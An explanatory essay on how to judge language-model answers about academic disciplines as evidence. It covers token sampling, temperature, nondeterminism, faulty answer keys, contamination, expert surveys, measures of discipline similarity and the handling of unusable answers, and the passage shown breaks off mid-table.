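# Judging language model answers about academic disciplines as evidence

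## What is being asked, and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them what an academic discipline has established, what its experts believe, how close it is to a neighbouring field, and who its leading figures are. The answers usually read well, but how much they reveal about the discipline depends on the kind of question and on how the model produced the answer.

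### Four kinds of question

Some questions ask about a fact that a discipline has settled, and a textbook usually contains the answer. One example is whether every continuous function on a closed interval reaches a maximum. Mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that it does, so a model that answers no is wrong.

The similar question "Do most economists think rent control helps?" is about what economists believe. A well-run survey would answer it, and the answer would be correct even if most economists were wrong about rent control.

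The question "How similar are physics and geology?" is about the disciplines themselves. Someone could answer it by counting how often the two fields cite each other, comparing what their students learn, or asking a panel of scientists for a rating from 0 to 10. These methods may give different results, and there is no proof that would settle the question.

Other questions are still unsettled within a discipline. For example, physicists do not know what dark matter is made of. A good reply makes this clear and lists the candidates. A reply that confidently names one particle is bad today, even if that particle later proves to be the right one.

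Everyday wording makes these questions hard to tell apart. A user who types "Does rent control work?" may want the evidence, economists' opinion or both, and a chatbot can easily mix the two in its answer. Each kind of question needs its own standard of correctness, so it helps to decide which kind is being asked before reading the reply.

### Five chatbots on information science

Information science is the study of how people collect, organise, store and find information. In *Conceptualizations of Information Science by Large Language Models*, Ali Shiri put five questions about the field to the chatbots ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google Gemini, Meta AI and Claude on December 5 and 6, 2024. The versions Shiri used are now two years old. Shiri asked for a definition of the field, whether it is a domain, whether it is a discipline or an interdisciplinary domain (and which disciplines belong to it),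 whether it has theories (and which are influential), and what research methods it uses.

The replies matched on the broad points. All five chatbots described information science as an interdisciplinary domain that has theories but no single unifying theory, and listed qualitative, quantitative and mixed methods.

The lists, however, differed. Every chatbot except Perplexity named linguistics as a related discipline. Only ChatGPT and Perplexity named law, and only Perplexity and Claude named archival science. Only Claude named anthropology, only ChatGPT named geography, and only Meta AI named psychology. The theories differed more. ChatGPT gave ten headings, including theories of how people look for information, for which it named the researchers Elfreda Chatman and Tom Wilson. Meta AI favored the techniques that search engines use to match a query to documents. Gemini offered theories better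 known from the study of media and technology, such as the diffusion of innovations. Every chatbot except Meta AI listed information theory, the mathematics of transmitting signals.

Shiri judged that the chatbots were right about the field's interdisciplinary nature but had an inadequate grasp of its core theories and methods. The first judgment is open to dispute. Petras, in *The identity of information science* (2024), argues that the field has a core of its own and that interdisciplinarity is an approach it takes, not its foundation. This view allows that information scientists borrow from other fields, but it is hard to reconcile with the replies from ChatGPT and Perplexity, which described the field as an interdisciplinary domain and not a single discipline. Scholars therefore still disagree on this part of Shiri's question, and five matching replies do not resolve the disagreement.

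### From training text to an answer

The way developers make these models partly explains why five products from different companies match so well on the definition but so poorly on the theories.

According to the *Glossary* that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes for its users, a model first learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. Nobody labels the sentences in that collection as true or false, so the model learns how people write about a discipline. The method works in large part because much of what people write is true, but experts would not always agree with a sentence that thousands of web pages repeat.

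After this stage, a model is still poor at answering questions, so developers tune it. In one common method, people rank two or more sample texts, and further training makes the model more likely to produce texts like the ones they ranked higher. Tuning makes replies clearer and more useful. It also reinforces whatever the rankers like, and someone who has never studied information science can still rank two definitions of it by style.

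Models' answers sometimes show signs of shared training text. Claude's reply to Shiri described a field concerned with the collection, classification, manipulation, storage and retrieval of information and, a little later, its dissemination. Meta's Llama 3.3 listed the same six activities in the same order in its *information science* article for LLMpedia, an online encyclopedia that language models write from memory. Two models from rival companies are unlikely to have produced that sequence independently. More probably, both were trained on the same widely copied definition, in which case their agreement is little better evidence than a single source.

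After training, the model produces a reply one piece at a time. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words, about three and a half English characters long on average for Claude. At each step the model assigns a score to every token that could come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a random draw picks one token, and the process starts again with that token added to the text. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. The programming site Real Python gives the rule: the program divides each score by the temperature before it converts the scores into probabilities. With scores s and temperature T, the probability of token i is

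exp(s_i / T) ÷ (the sum of exp(s_j / T) over all candidate tokens j)

Suppose the text so far is "Physics and geology are" and only three words can come next: "related" with a score of 2, "distinct" with 1 and "similar" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The probability of "related" rises to 87 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51 percent at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of zero, the program takes the word with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. Every later token depends on the word chosen, so if it is "distinct", the reply is likely to go on to explain the distinctions.

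A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a cutoff of June 2026 for that model, which was released on September 1, 2026. Anthropic lists the same cutoff for its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Older models with earlier cutoffs remain in service. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6. If a mathematician proved a theorem in August 2026, none of these models learned of the proof in training, and any of them may still describe the problem as open.

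A web search can fill the gap. The system fetches documents that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the user's text before the model writes its reply. This makes recent facts available and gives the reader sources to check, but it also makes the reply depend on what the search returned. Perplexity, which works this way, gave Shiri a theory that no other chatbot listed, "human information coordinating behaviour", from an article by Amanda Spink published in 2000. Spink published an article that year titled *Toward a Theoretical Framework for Information Science*, and Shiri's prompt had asked for "theoretical frameworks in Information Science". The search may have simply matched the title. Nobody has a record of what Perplexity retrieved, so this is a guess, but an obscure item could enter a list of influential theories in this way.

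Users cannot always tell whether a model searched the web for a reply or relied on memory alone. Claude models, for instance, can use web search as a tool, but Anthropic's *Models overview* notes that an organisation's administrator can disable it. The same model may therefore use the web to answer a question at one organisation and answer the same question from memory at another.

### Why identical questions get different answers

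Two colleagues can type the same question on the same afternoon and get opposite answers. Often the model has received different text from each of them, because a chatbot may add stored instructions about the user and earlier messages to the question. The chatbot may also send the question to a different version of the model. Even if the text and the model are identical, the random selection of words can still make the replies differ.

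Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, but not all of it. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on questions about compass directions and found no combination of settings that made all six produce exactly the same output every time. The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it returns 0.1 if it does the subtraction first.

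Two identical requests can produce slightly different token scores because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics chips divide up their sums. The scores therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is at that moment. The difference is usually far too small to matter, but it can swap the order of two tokens with almost equal scores. Many engineers blamed the thousands of calculations that the chips carry out at once, which can finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) showed that this is mostly not the cause.

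The company tested this by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B a thousand times at temperature zero, and got 80 different replies. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all thousand replies were the same. Their finding also fits a result from Blackwell and colleagues, in which the only model that gave the same answer every time ran on a single Mac. Blackwell and colleagues attributed this to the absence of parallel machines, but a computer with one user also has no changing load.

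Both birthplaces are correct. When replies differ in wording but agree in substance, counting distinct texts exaggerates how much a model's factual claims vary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has a negligible effect on tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. It also found that models with shorter answers are affected less, because their answers contain fewer tokens that rounding could change. Answers that are a single number or a yes or no are therefore more consistent than essays, unless the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to competing answers.

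Setting the temperature to zero hides how evenly a model is split between answers. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 55 percent and "no" 45 percent will answer yes nearly every time, so the reader won't see how likely "no" was. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, quotes Miller's warning that a lower temperature may reduce the visible variation only by biasing the result. In a true-or-false example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 moved the expected value from 2/3 to 3/4.

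Many recent models no longer let the user choose the temperature. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature other than the default. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, this later model always reasons before it answers, and users can set the effort but can't turn the reasoning off. To find out how consistently such a model gives the same answer, a user has to submit the question several times and see how much the answers vary, which is called repeated sampling. Each submission, together with its answer, is a run.

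### Accuracy, consistency, coherence and plausibility

People call an answer "reliable" for at least four reasons. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, answers match the chosen standard of correctness, and it is the only one of the four that concerns the world outside the model. Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer across identical runs. Coherence is how well its answers to related or reworded questions fit together. Plausibility is how closely an answer resembles an expert's, whether or not it is right.

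Suppose researchers surveyed geographers about whether physical geography is closer to geology or to human geography, with no third option, and 30 percent chose geology. The other 70 percent must have chosen human geography. Someone then asks three language models to estimate each percentage in two consecutive questions, and repeats the pair three times.

| Model | Share choosing geology | Share choosing human geography | Quality of the answers |
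|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60, 60 | Consistent |
| B | 50, 60, 75 | 50, 40, 25 | Coherent |
| C | 45, 80, 55, each with a fluent paragraph on the field's history | 70, 65, 35, with more of the same | Plausible |

Model A gives the same two figures in every run, but they add up to 120 percent. Model B's two figures always add up to 100 percent, but its estimate changes from run to run. Model C's figures also change between runs and don't always add up to 100 percent, yet someone who saw only one of its replies would probably trust it most. None of the three models ever gives 30 percent as the geology share.

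Real models can also become less accurate while their answers stay almost as consistent and follow from their reasoning almost as often. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models sixty graduate microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage, and ran every version five times. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the irrelevant passage cut correct answers from 62 to 49 percent. Consistency fell only from 0.878 to 0.869, on a scale where 1 means the same answer in all five runs. The share of replies whose final answer followed from the reasoning above it fell only from 86 to 85 percent. (Akimitsu calls this last measure coherence, in a narrower sense that applies within one reply.) A reader who checked only these two measures would have missed almost all of the drop in accuracy.

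Consistency among a model's answers can even be a bad sign. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared how uniformly models applied medical concepts across related prompts with how prone they were to certain known medical mistakes. Models that applied the concepts more uniformly were more prone to the mistakes, after adjustment for their scores on tests of medical knowledge. But within a single model, uniformity on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would occur.

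Readers first notice whether an answer is plausible, but a single answer doesn't show how many other plausible answers the model could have given. In *Not Quite 'Ask a Librarian'*, Dinneen and Bubinger (2021) asked GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's, where library and information science belongs among the disciplines, and kept three answers. One placed it between the social and natural sciences. Another placed it between the social sciences and the humanities, leaning toward the humanities. Dinneen and Bubinger found both views plausible. If they had stopped at one answer, they would not have known that the next run would place the field differently.

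Shiri ran each question only once on each chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT's omission of anthropology was a stable feature of the model or chance. The comparison also mixed products that search the web with products that may have relied on memory, so a difference between two lists may not reflect a difference between two models. Most importantly, Shiri had no reference answer, meaning an agreed list of the field's theories against which to score the replies, and relied on one researcher's reading of them. That reading is also inconsistent. In the text of the study, all five chatbots name sociology, but in the table Perplexity and Gemini name the broader "social sciences" instead. In one passage, only ChatGPT and Claude mention sense-making, a well-known theory of how people cope with gaps in what they know, but in the table and a later passage Meta AI mentions it too. These are small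 slips in a study that Shiri called exploratory, but a second reader would probably have caught them.

Shiri advised consulting several models because together they covered more of the field's theories than any one of them did. But merging five lists also merges their errors, and without a reference answer nobody can tell which entries to remove.

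## Deciding what would make an answer correct

Scoring an answer requires a reference answer, which Shiri's comparison lacked. Sometimes a textbook supplies one in a minute. In other cases experts need weeks to produce one, and people can still dispute it.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics has the strictest standard. A person or a program can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where every statement has one exact meaning and every step must follow by a fixed rule from the axioms or from earlier steps. A small program called a kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if one breaks a rule.

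Readers of an ordinary proof rarely check every line, so they rely partly on the author's reputation. The kernel checks every line, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a Fields medallist or a program that usually produces nonsense.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down after a finite time. The question was one of the Millennium Prize problems, and *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the important open problems that AI agents have solved. OpenAI also published a formal proof, so anyone who doubts the result can run a proof checker instead of trusting OpenAI or its model.

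Readers must still trust the checker's kernel and the wording of the theorem. The checker would also accept a proof about a slightly different and easier equation, so a mathematician has to read the formal statement and confirm that it expresses the original problem. This is far less work than checking the whole proof.

The main weakness of this standard is that it covers so little. Outside mathematics and parts of computer science, hardly anyone can state a discipline's claims precisely enough for a kernel to check them.

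*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) shows the kind of errors readers must catch themselves when they have no proof checker. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly weak model by then, wrote eight proofs for three research questions that mathematicians had drawn from their own work, and all eight failed. An automatic search matched 16 of the 22 citations to real papers, and on closer inspection none of the other six was confirmed as invented. But every proof relied on at least one important claim that it did not justify. One proof took two probability measures to be equivalent, called this a "fundamental result in constructive field theory", and reasoned correctly from there. That claim was exactly what the question was testing, and because it is false, the proof could not have passed that line in Lean.

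### Answer keys and the mistakes in them

Most tests of language models use an answer key, a list of questions with a correct answer for each. Scoring takes almost no work once the key exists, but making a good key takes a lot. For *SuperGPQA* (2025), a multiple-choice test covering 285 disciplines, experts spent more than 30 minutes on each suspicious question they rechecked.

Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for problems whose answers nobody had published and nobody could guess. They collected 50, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. The same formula can be written in many ways, so they usually supplied values for the constants and asked for a number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3 each. Less than two years earlier,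 *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) had found that the models of the day could not solve most research-level problems.

Chandra and colleagues initially gave Astra a lower score because they had marked it wrong on several other problems. When they went back to the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Astra's answers matched all the corrected solutions. Its one remaining failure was on a problem that asked for an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution depends on reading the question rather loosely.

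Rechecking the key only where a model disagrees with it misses any mistake that the model and the expert share. Shared mistakes are unlikely when the answer is a number that nobody could guess, because independent errors seldom produce the same wrong number. However, some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so their solutions and Astra's may not be fully independent. Chandra and colleagues also ran the full test only once per model. By the usual statistical formula, a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 90 percent to nearly 100 percent.

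Faulty keys are common. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six widely used physics tests. Of 308 apparent errors by models, the auditors blamed 194 on a faulty question or key, 95 on the grading program and only 19 on the model. In one case, the key had √6P/18 for the tension in a rope and the model answered P/(3√6), which is equal, but the program gave the model zero. In another, a question about the energy of a system of interacting spins didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four.

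The auditors threw out 86 of the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of very hard questions. A model that answered the other 116 perfectly, and matched none of the faulty answer keys, would have scored only 57 percent on the original set. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3 percent on the original set and 78.7 percent on the remaining questions, so someone who saw only the original score would have badly underestimated the model.

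The corrected scores may be slightly too high, though. On four of the six tests, including this one, the auditors checked only questions where the grader had rejected all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts. They could therefore find right answers that the grader had marked wrong, but not wrong answers that it had marked right.

Even a perfect answer key covers only the final answer. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. The best models scored above 95 percent, but models sometimes reached a correct answer by reasoning that did not support it. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics test, also warns that a matching number does not prove the argument valid. A test can also give marks for intermediate results. *PRL-Bench* (2026) does this with a marking scheme fixed in advance, but GPT-5 does the marking, so the reader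 has to trust a second model.

Keys also cover some disciplines much better than others. The table gives the number of questions in five of SuperGPQA's thirteen broad disciplines, the share that need calculation, and the margin of error for a model that scores about 60 percent.

| Discipline | Questions | Need calculation | Margin of error (95 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 9,838 | 66% | ±1 point |
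| Engineering | 7,892 | 55% | ±1 point |
| Medicine | 2,755 | 3% | ±2 points |
| Philosophy | 347 | 0.3% | ±5 points |
| Sociology | 143 | 2% | ±8 points |

Science, engineering and medicine make up 77 percent of the test, so the overall score is weak evidence about sociology. Some of the 285 narrower disciplines may have as few as 50 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points. The best overall score in early 2025 was DeepSeek-R1's 61.82 percent, which is now out of date. In 2026, GPT-5.6-Sol's corrected scores on the six physics tests ranged from 79 to 95 percent, but these are different tests in a single discipline, so they don't show how far models have improved in philosophy or agriculture.

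### When the answers were in the training data

If a test's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may score well by remembering them. This is contamination.

Some of SuperGPQA's annotators had trusted websites that publish exercises with solutions, and many of the solutions were wrong. Models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini often gave the same wrong answers, with the same wrong working. The developers learned to be suspicious whenever several models chose the same incorrect option, because either the answer key was wrong or the models had memorised the same bad web page. Agreement between models can therefore come from a shared mistake as easily as from a shared definition.

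Test developers guard against memorised answers in several ways. Sherburn (2026) keeps the tasks secret in *TasteVal*, a test of how well models design experiments. PHYRD's developers plan to keep adding dated problems from newly published research. Many of Chandra and colleagues' contributors changed a problem from one of their own papers, so that a model couldn't pass by repeating what it had read. One had published a calculation about black holes in five dimensions and asked for the four-dimensional version. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the published five-dimensional formulas anyway and got it wrong.

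Checks for contamination can go wrong too. The post *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* included a figure showing which models had memorised which papers. A commenter pointed out that the figure listed Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, as having memorised a paper from December 2025.

Users often want a model to recall what it has memorised. When Chandra and colleagues switched off web search, Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems, and no score among the five systems tested changed by more than five problems. They concluded that models have memorised much of the physics literature. This recall is useful to someone who wants to know what the literature contains.

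A model's score on questions it remembers does not reliably predict its score on new ones. Suppose a model correctly reports that 62 percent of geographers agreed with some statement in a 2023 survey. If the survey was in its training data, the correct answer is almost no evidence of how well the model can estimate geographers' views on a question that nobody has asked them. A better test uses a survey published after the model's training cutoff, with web search turned off. For Claude Fable 5.2, whose cutoff is June 2026, a survey from the autumn of 2026 would be suitable.

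### Asking the experts what they think

For a question about what experts believe, the standard is what they said when asked, so the reference answer is a distribution of their responses. Suppose 45 percent of a discipline's members reject a claim, 30 percent are unsure and 25 percent accept it. Rejection is the most common answer, but a model that replies "most experts reject this" is wrong, because 55 percent don't. Expert consensus exists only where views are concentrated on one answer.

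A few disciplines have existing surveys, such as the panels of economists that publish their members' votes. In other disciplines, someone has to run a survey, and small surveys are imprecise. If 60 percent of 40 respondents agree with a statement, the margin of error is about 15 points either way. Estimates of 50 percent from one model and 70 percent from another would both fall within that margin.

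A larger sample does not necessarily make a survey representative. If physical geographers reply to a survey about geography more often than human geographers do, a thousand replies will still give a biased picture of the discipline. Surveys also go out of date, and small changes in wording can shift the result. It is best to record the reference answer as a range, with the exact question, the group surveyed and the date.

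### Disciplines have more than one map

A question about how close two disciplines are may have several defensible answers, even with excellent data. *Using text analysis to quantify the similarity and evolution of scientific disciplines* (Dias, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) used about 20 million papers published from 1991 to 2014 to measure the distance between every pair of 225 specialties in three ways.

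One measure used an official classification by experts that arranges specialties in a tree. Two specialties are one step apart if they belong to the same discipline, two steps if they share only a broader domain such as the natural sciences, and three otherwise. Another measure used citations between fields.

The third compared vocabulary. If p(w) and q(w) are the shares of word w in the abstracts of the two fields, the formula simplifies to

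distance = 1 − 2 × (sum of p(w) × q(w)) ÷ (sum of p(w)² + sum of q(w)²)

The distance is 0 between two fields that use each word at the same rate as each other, and 1 between two fields with no words in common. In a simplified example, physicists and geologists use only three words. Physicists use "energy" 60 percent of the time, "model" 40 percent and "rock" never. Geologists use "energy" 20 percent of the time and the other two words 40 percent each. The distance is 1 − 0.56 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.36.

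Dias and colleagues then checked whether the three measures put the pairs of specialties in the same order. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For papers from 2003 to 2014, citations and vocabulary agreed fairly well, at 0.84. The experts' tree agreed much less with citations (0.47) and vocabulary (0.43). This is partly because the tree's scale has only three values and can't reproduce a fine ranking. There is also some real disagreement. The tree puts medicinal chemistry under medicine and therefore as far as possible from every branch of chemistry, while citations and vocabulary both put it close to the natural sciences.

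Groupings based on citations and vocabulary also differ in places. All five humanities disciplines form one group by vocabulary, but history and philosophy are grouped with the social sciences by citations.

If a model's answer is that philosophy is closer to the social sciences than to literature, the answer is right by one good measure and wrong by another. More data will not settle this, because the measures capture different relationships. An evaluator can name one measure in the question and score the answer against it. Alternatively, the evaluator can use only comparisons on which all the measures agree, such as one between a pair of disciplines that they all put close together and a pair that they all put far apart. A model that ranks the distant pair as closer has made a clear mistake.

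### Grading answers to unsettled questions

Nobody knows what dark matter is made of, so an answer key can't include the correct answer. An expert can still check whether an answer lists the serious candidates, describes the evidence correctly and makes clear what is unknown.

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had scientists grade answers about their own papers. The researchers used 68 questions and answers to draw up a list of 20 kinds of error in seven categories, then tested it with ten more scientists. One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones. A developer noted that it lacked detail. The expert saw that it left out the main early test, which had taught the engineers most of their lessons, and classed this as an error of chronology. The list also seemed to help the scientists. They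 noticed wrong and incomplete answers without it, but caught more invented details and bad citations when they used it.

Expert grading also works where published results conflict. Life cycle assessment estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal, and its results depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) report that estimates of bioenergy emissions range from −56 to 163 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule. They asked 17 practitioners to review answers from eleven models without telling them which model wrote each answer. The practitioners found inaccurate or misleading information in 37 percent of the answers. The models date from early 2025, so that percentage is out of date, but the marking scheme is still good. It marks accuracy and quality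 of explanation separately, so fluent writing can hide errors less easily.

The main weakness of the method is that the experts may disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this disagreement in *TASTE* by asking ten researchers in AI safety, who try to prevent harm from AI systems, to score 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. Two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

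Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss the proposals in pairs and revise their scores. They kept only comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that a researcher would match the label on 77 percent of the 92 remaining pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it on 60 percent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, and the lowest-scoring model matched it on about 41 percent.

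With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even a score of 41 percent does not show that a model prefers bad proposals. Still, GPT-5.6-Sol, which got most of the corrected physics questions right, scored at about chance here.

Disagreement among experts also limits how well any model can score. Suppose a share m of experts prefers the more popular proposal in each pair, and the label comes from one expert picked at random. A perfect model would always choose the more popular proposal and match the label with probability m. Two random experts agree with each other with probability m² + (1 − m)². If that is 77 percent, m is about 87 percent, so a perfect model would score about 87 percent.

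This assumes that every pair is equally contested. If the experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the perfect model would score only 77. In general, if two experts agree at a rate a, the best possible score lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) ÷ 2. Agreement on the researchers' first judgments was 53 percent, so the best possible score was between 53 and 62 percent, and even a model that knew the field's opinions perfectly would have looked like a failure. The calculation also assumes that the experts are interchangeable, which is only roughly true of TASTE because its labels come from the most confident experts.

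Baig and colleagues traced 17 percent of the disagreement to one researcher misreading a proposal, an error that discussion can fix. But 23 percent came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and 21 percent from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. More discussion might not remove these differences, and perhaps it shouldn't.

The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated this figure, and it matches the schedule in the paper. The schedule still adds up to about 90 hours of expert time, or roughly an hour for each pair included in the test.

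An automatic rule for what counts as agreement would save this effort, but it can let disputed items through. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes keeping an item only if it has at least three experts and at least 60 percent agreement. If agreement means the share on the larger side, the 60 percent threshold excludes no items when three experts choose between two options, because at least two of them (67 percent) always agree.

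Some answers can be scored by experimental results instead of expert opinion. In Sherburn's TasteVal, a model designs a series of experiments on a problem in AI research, another program carries them out, and the score depends on what they achieve. The best human expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 percent range 1.15 to 4.37). This result doesn't contradict TASTE, because judging written proposals and designing experiments are different skills. But both are presented as tests of research taste, and they give opposite impressions of how models compare with experts.

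*TastyBench* uses the speed at which a paper gathers citations, a result that is easier to obtain because it requires no experts. But fashionable papers also gather citations faster, so citation speed is a poor measure of whether the work was good.

### How to choose a standard

The following steps work for a single question or for a test with hundreds of them.

1. Rewrite the question until it asks for only one kind of thing. "Does rent control work?" could become "What share of economists think rent control has made housing more affordable?"
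2. Pick the strictest standard that fits. For a settled fact, use a formal proof if there is one and a checked key if not. Use a survey for experts' opinions and a named measure for the similarity of disciplines. For an unsettled question, ask experts to grade the argument, or use later results if they exist.
3. Write down the reference answer, with its range, source and date, before looking at any model's answer. It is easy to talk oneself into a standard that a fluent reply happens to meet.
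4. Have someone else check the key. They should look at every question where a good model disagrees with it, and also at a random sample of those where the model agrees.
5. Compare the date of the reference answer with the model's training cutoff. If the answer is older, treat a match as possible recall.
6. If the standard rests on judgment, get two experts to answer the same questions separately. If they agree 70 percent of the time, the best possible score is somewhere between 70 and 82 percent, and a model that scores 70 is doing well.
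7. If no standard fits, don't score the answer. It may still be a useful source of ideas to look up.

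## Counting the answers that cannot be used

A model asked a hundred times to rate the similarity of physics and geology from 0 to 10 may return some apologies, a few blank replies and an essay with no number in it. These answers are unusable because they can't be compared with a reference answer. An evaluator who drops them without reporting it can make a poor model look good.

### What to do with each kind

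Unusable answers have different causes, so one rule can't cover them all.

| Reply | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the connection failed | A timeout | Rerun it and report how often this happened |
| Refusal | "I can't compare academic fields" | Keep it and report refusals apart |
| Empty or repetitive text | The same word fifty times | Count it as unusable, even if a rerun works |
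| Right content, wrong format | "Seven out of ten" instead of 7 | Repair it by a rule written in advance |
| Entry outside the permitted list | "Earth science" when the list has "geology" | Repair it if the rule lists it as a synonym, otherwise score it as wrong |
| Invented name | A physicist who never existed | Score it as wrong |
| Duplicate | The same physicist at numbers 4 and 31 | Count the name once and leave the second place empty |
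| "I don't know" | "Nobody has settled this" | Report it apart and check it against the reference answer |

Rerunning a question is harmless when the failure had nothing to do with the question, as with a dropped connection. But a refusal is usually a response to the question itself, so replacing it with a rerun discards a result.

Invented names count as wrong answers. A list that includes a physicist who never existed, or a gene symbol that belongs to no gene, contains a false claim. An evaluator who deletes such entries as "invalid" before scoring removes the errors that a reader most needs to know about.

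### What to divide by

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions. Twenty of the answers are unusable, and 60 of the other 80 are right. The model is right on 60 ÷ 80 = 75 percent of its usable answers and on 60 ÷ 100 = 60 percent of all the questions. The first figure shows how far to trust a usable answer, and the second shows how often asking the model produces a right answer.

Neither figure shows how well the model would have done if it had answered everything. If it would have got all 20 missing answers wrong, its accuracy would be 60 percent, and if it would have got them all right, 80 percent. In general, with N questions, c right answers and u unusable ones, the accuracy lies between

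c ÷ N and (c + u) ÷ N

This range is as wide as the share of unusable answers. If that share is 1 percent, the evaluator can more or less ignore it. If it is 20 percent, the range is 20 points wide, and asking ten times as many questions won't narrow it unless a smaller share of the answers is unusable. The ordinary margin of error adds to this uncertainty.

The same method works for ratings. If 80 usable ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 average 6, and 20 are missing, the average of all 100 could be anywhere from 4.8 to 6.8.

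Leaving out failures can inflate a model's score if they fall mainly on hard questions. Suppose 70 of the 100 questions are easy and 30 are hard, and all 20 failures are on hard ones. The model gets 56 of the 70 easy questions right and 4 of the 10 hard ones it answers, so its published score is 60 out of 80, or 75 percent. If it would have done equally well on the missing hard questions, it would have got 8 more right, for a total of 68 percent. The published score would be a fair estimate for all 100 questions if the failures were random, but in this case it is 7 points too high. Similarly, if a model declines mainly on contested questions, its score mostly reflects the settled part of the discipline, where a reader needs the least help.

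The bounds also show when two models can be safely compared. If a second model gives 100 usable answers and gets 70 right, its score of 70 percent is lower than the first model's 75 percent but within that model's range of 60 to 80. We therefore can't tell which model would do better on the whole set.

### Twenty-two models asked to name physicists

Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, measured several kinds of failure separately. They used a benchmark called LLMScholarBench to ask 22 models for lists of leading physicists. Some requests were for the top 5 or top 100 experts, and others were for experts in a particular field, decade or career stage. The rest were for "statistical twins" of a named person, meaning physicists with a similar research focus and publication record. The named people included physicists, politicians such as Emmanuel Macron, and people who don't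 exist.

They sent most models each request 62 times over a month, and tried again up to twice if a reply was unusable. Google's two Gemini models got about 20 rounds over ten days. The benchmark has five measures of technical quality:

- Validity is the share of requests that produced a usable list within three attempts.
- Refusal is the share of all attempts in which the model declined.
- Duplication is the share of entries in a list that repeat a name.
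- Consistency is the overlap between one list and the next: the number of names in both, divided by the number in either.
- Factual accuracy is the share of different names that match an author in the records of the American Physical Society, which run from 1893 to 2020.

Four more measures describe the people on the lists, such as the balance of men and women.

Validity ranged from 43 percent (gpt-oss-20b) to about 100 percent (five models). Factual accuracy ranged from 63 percent (Qwen3-30B) to 93 percent (DeepSeek V3.1), and consistency from 0.14 (Llama 4 Scout) to 0.61 (Llama 3.3 8B). The highest duplication rate was 12 percent (Mistral Small 3.2). Stronger models have since replaced most of these, so the rates are dated, but they still show how much the denominator matters.

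Espín-Noboa and Méndez calculated factual accuracy only from usable lists. The last two columns below add the bounds, which are approximate because they are products of averages.

| Model | Requests with a usable list | Real names in usable lists | If missing lists had no real names | If missing lists had only real names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 65% | 93% | 60% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 91% | 65% | 94% |
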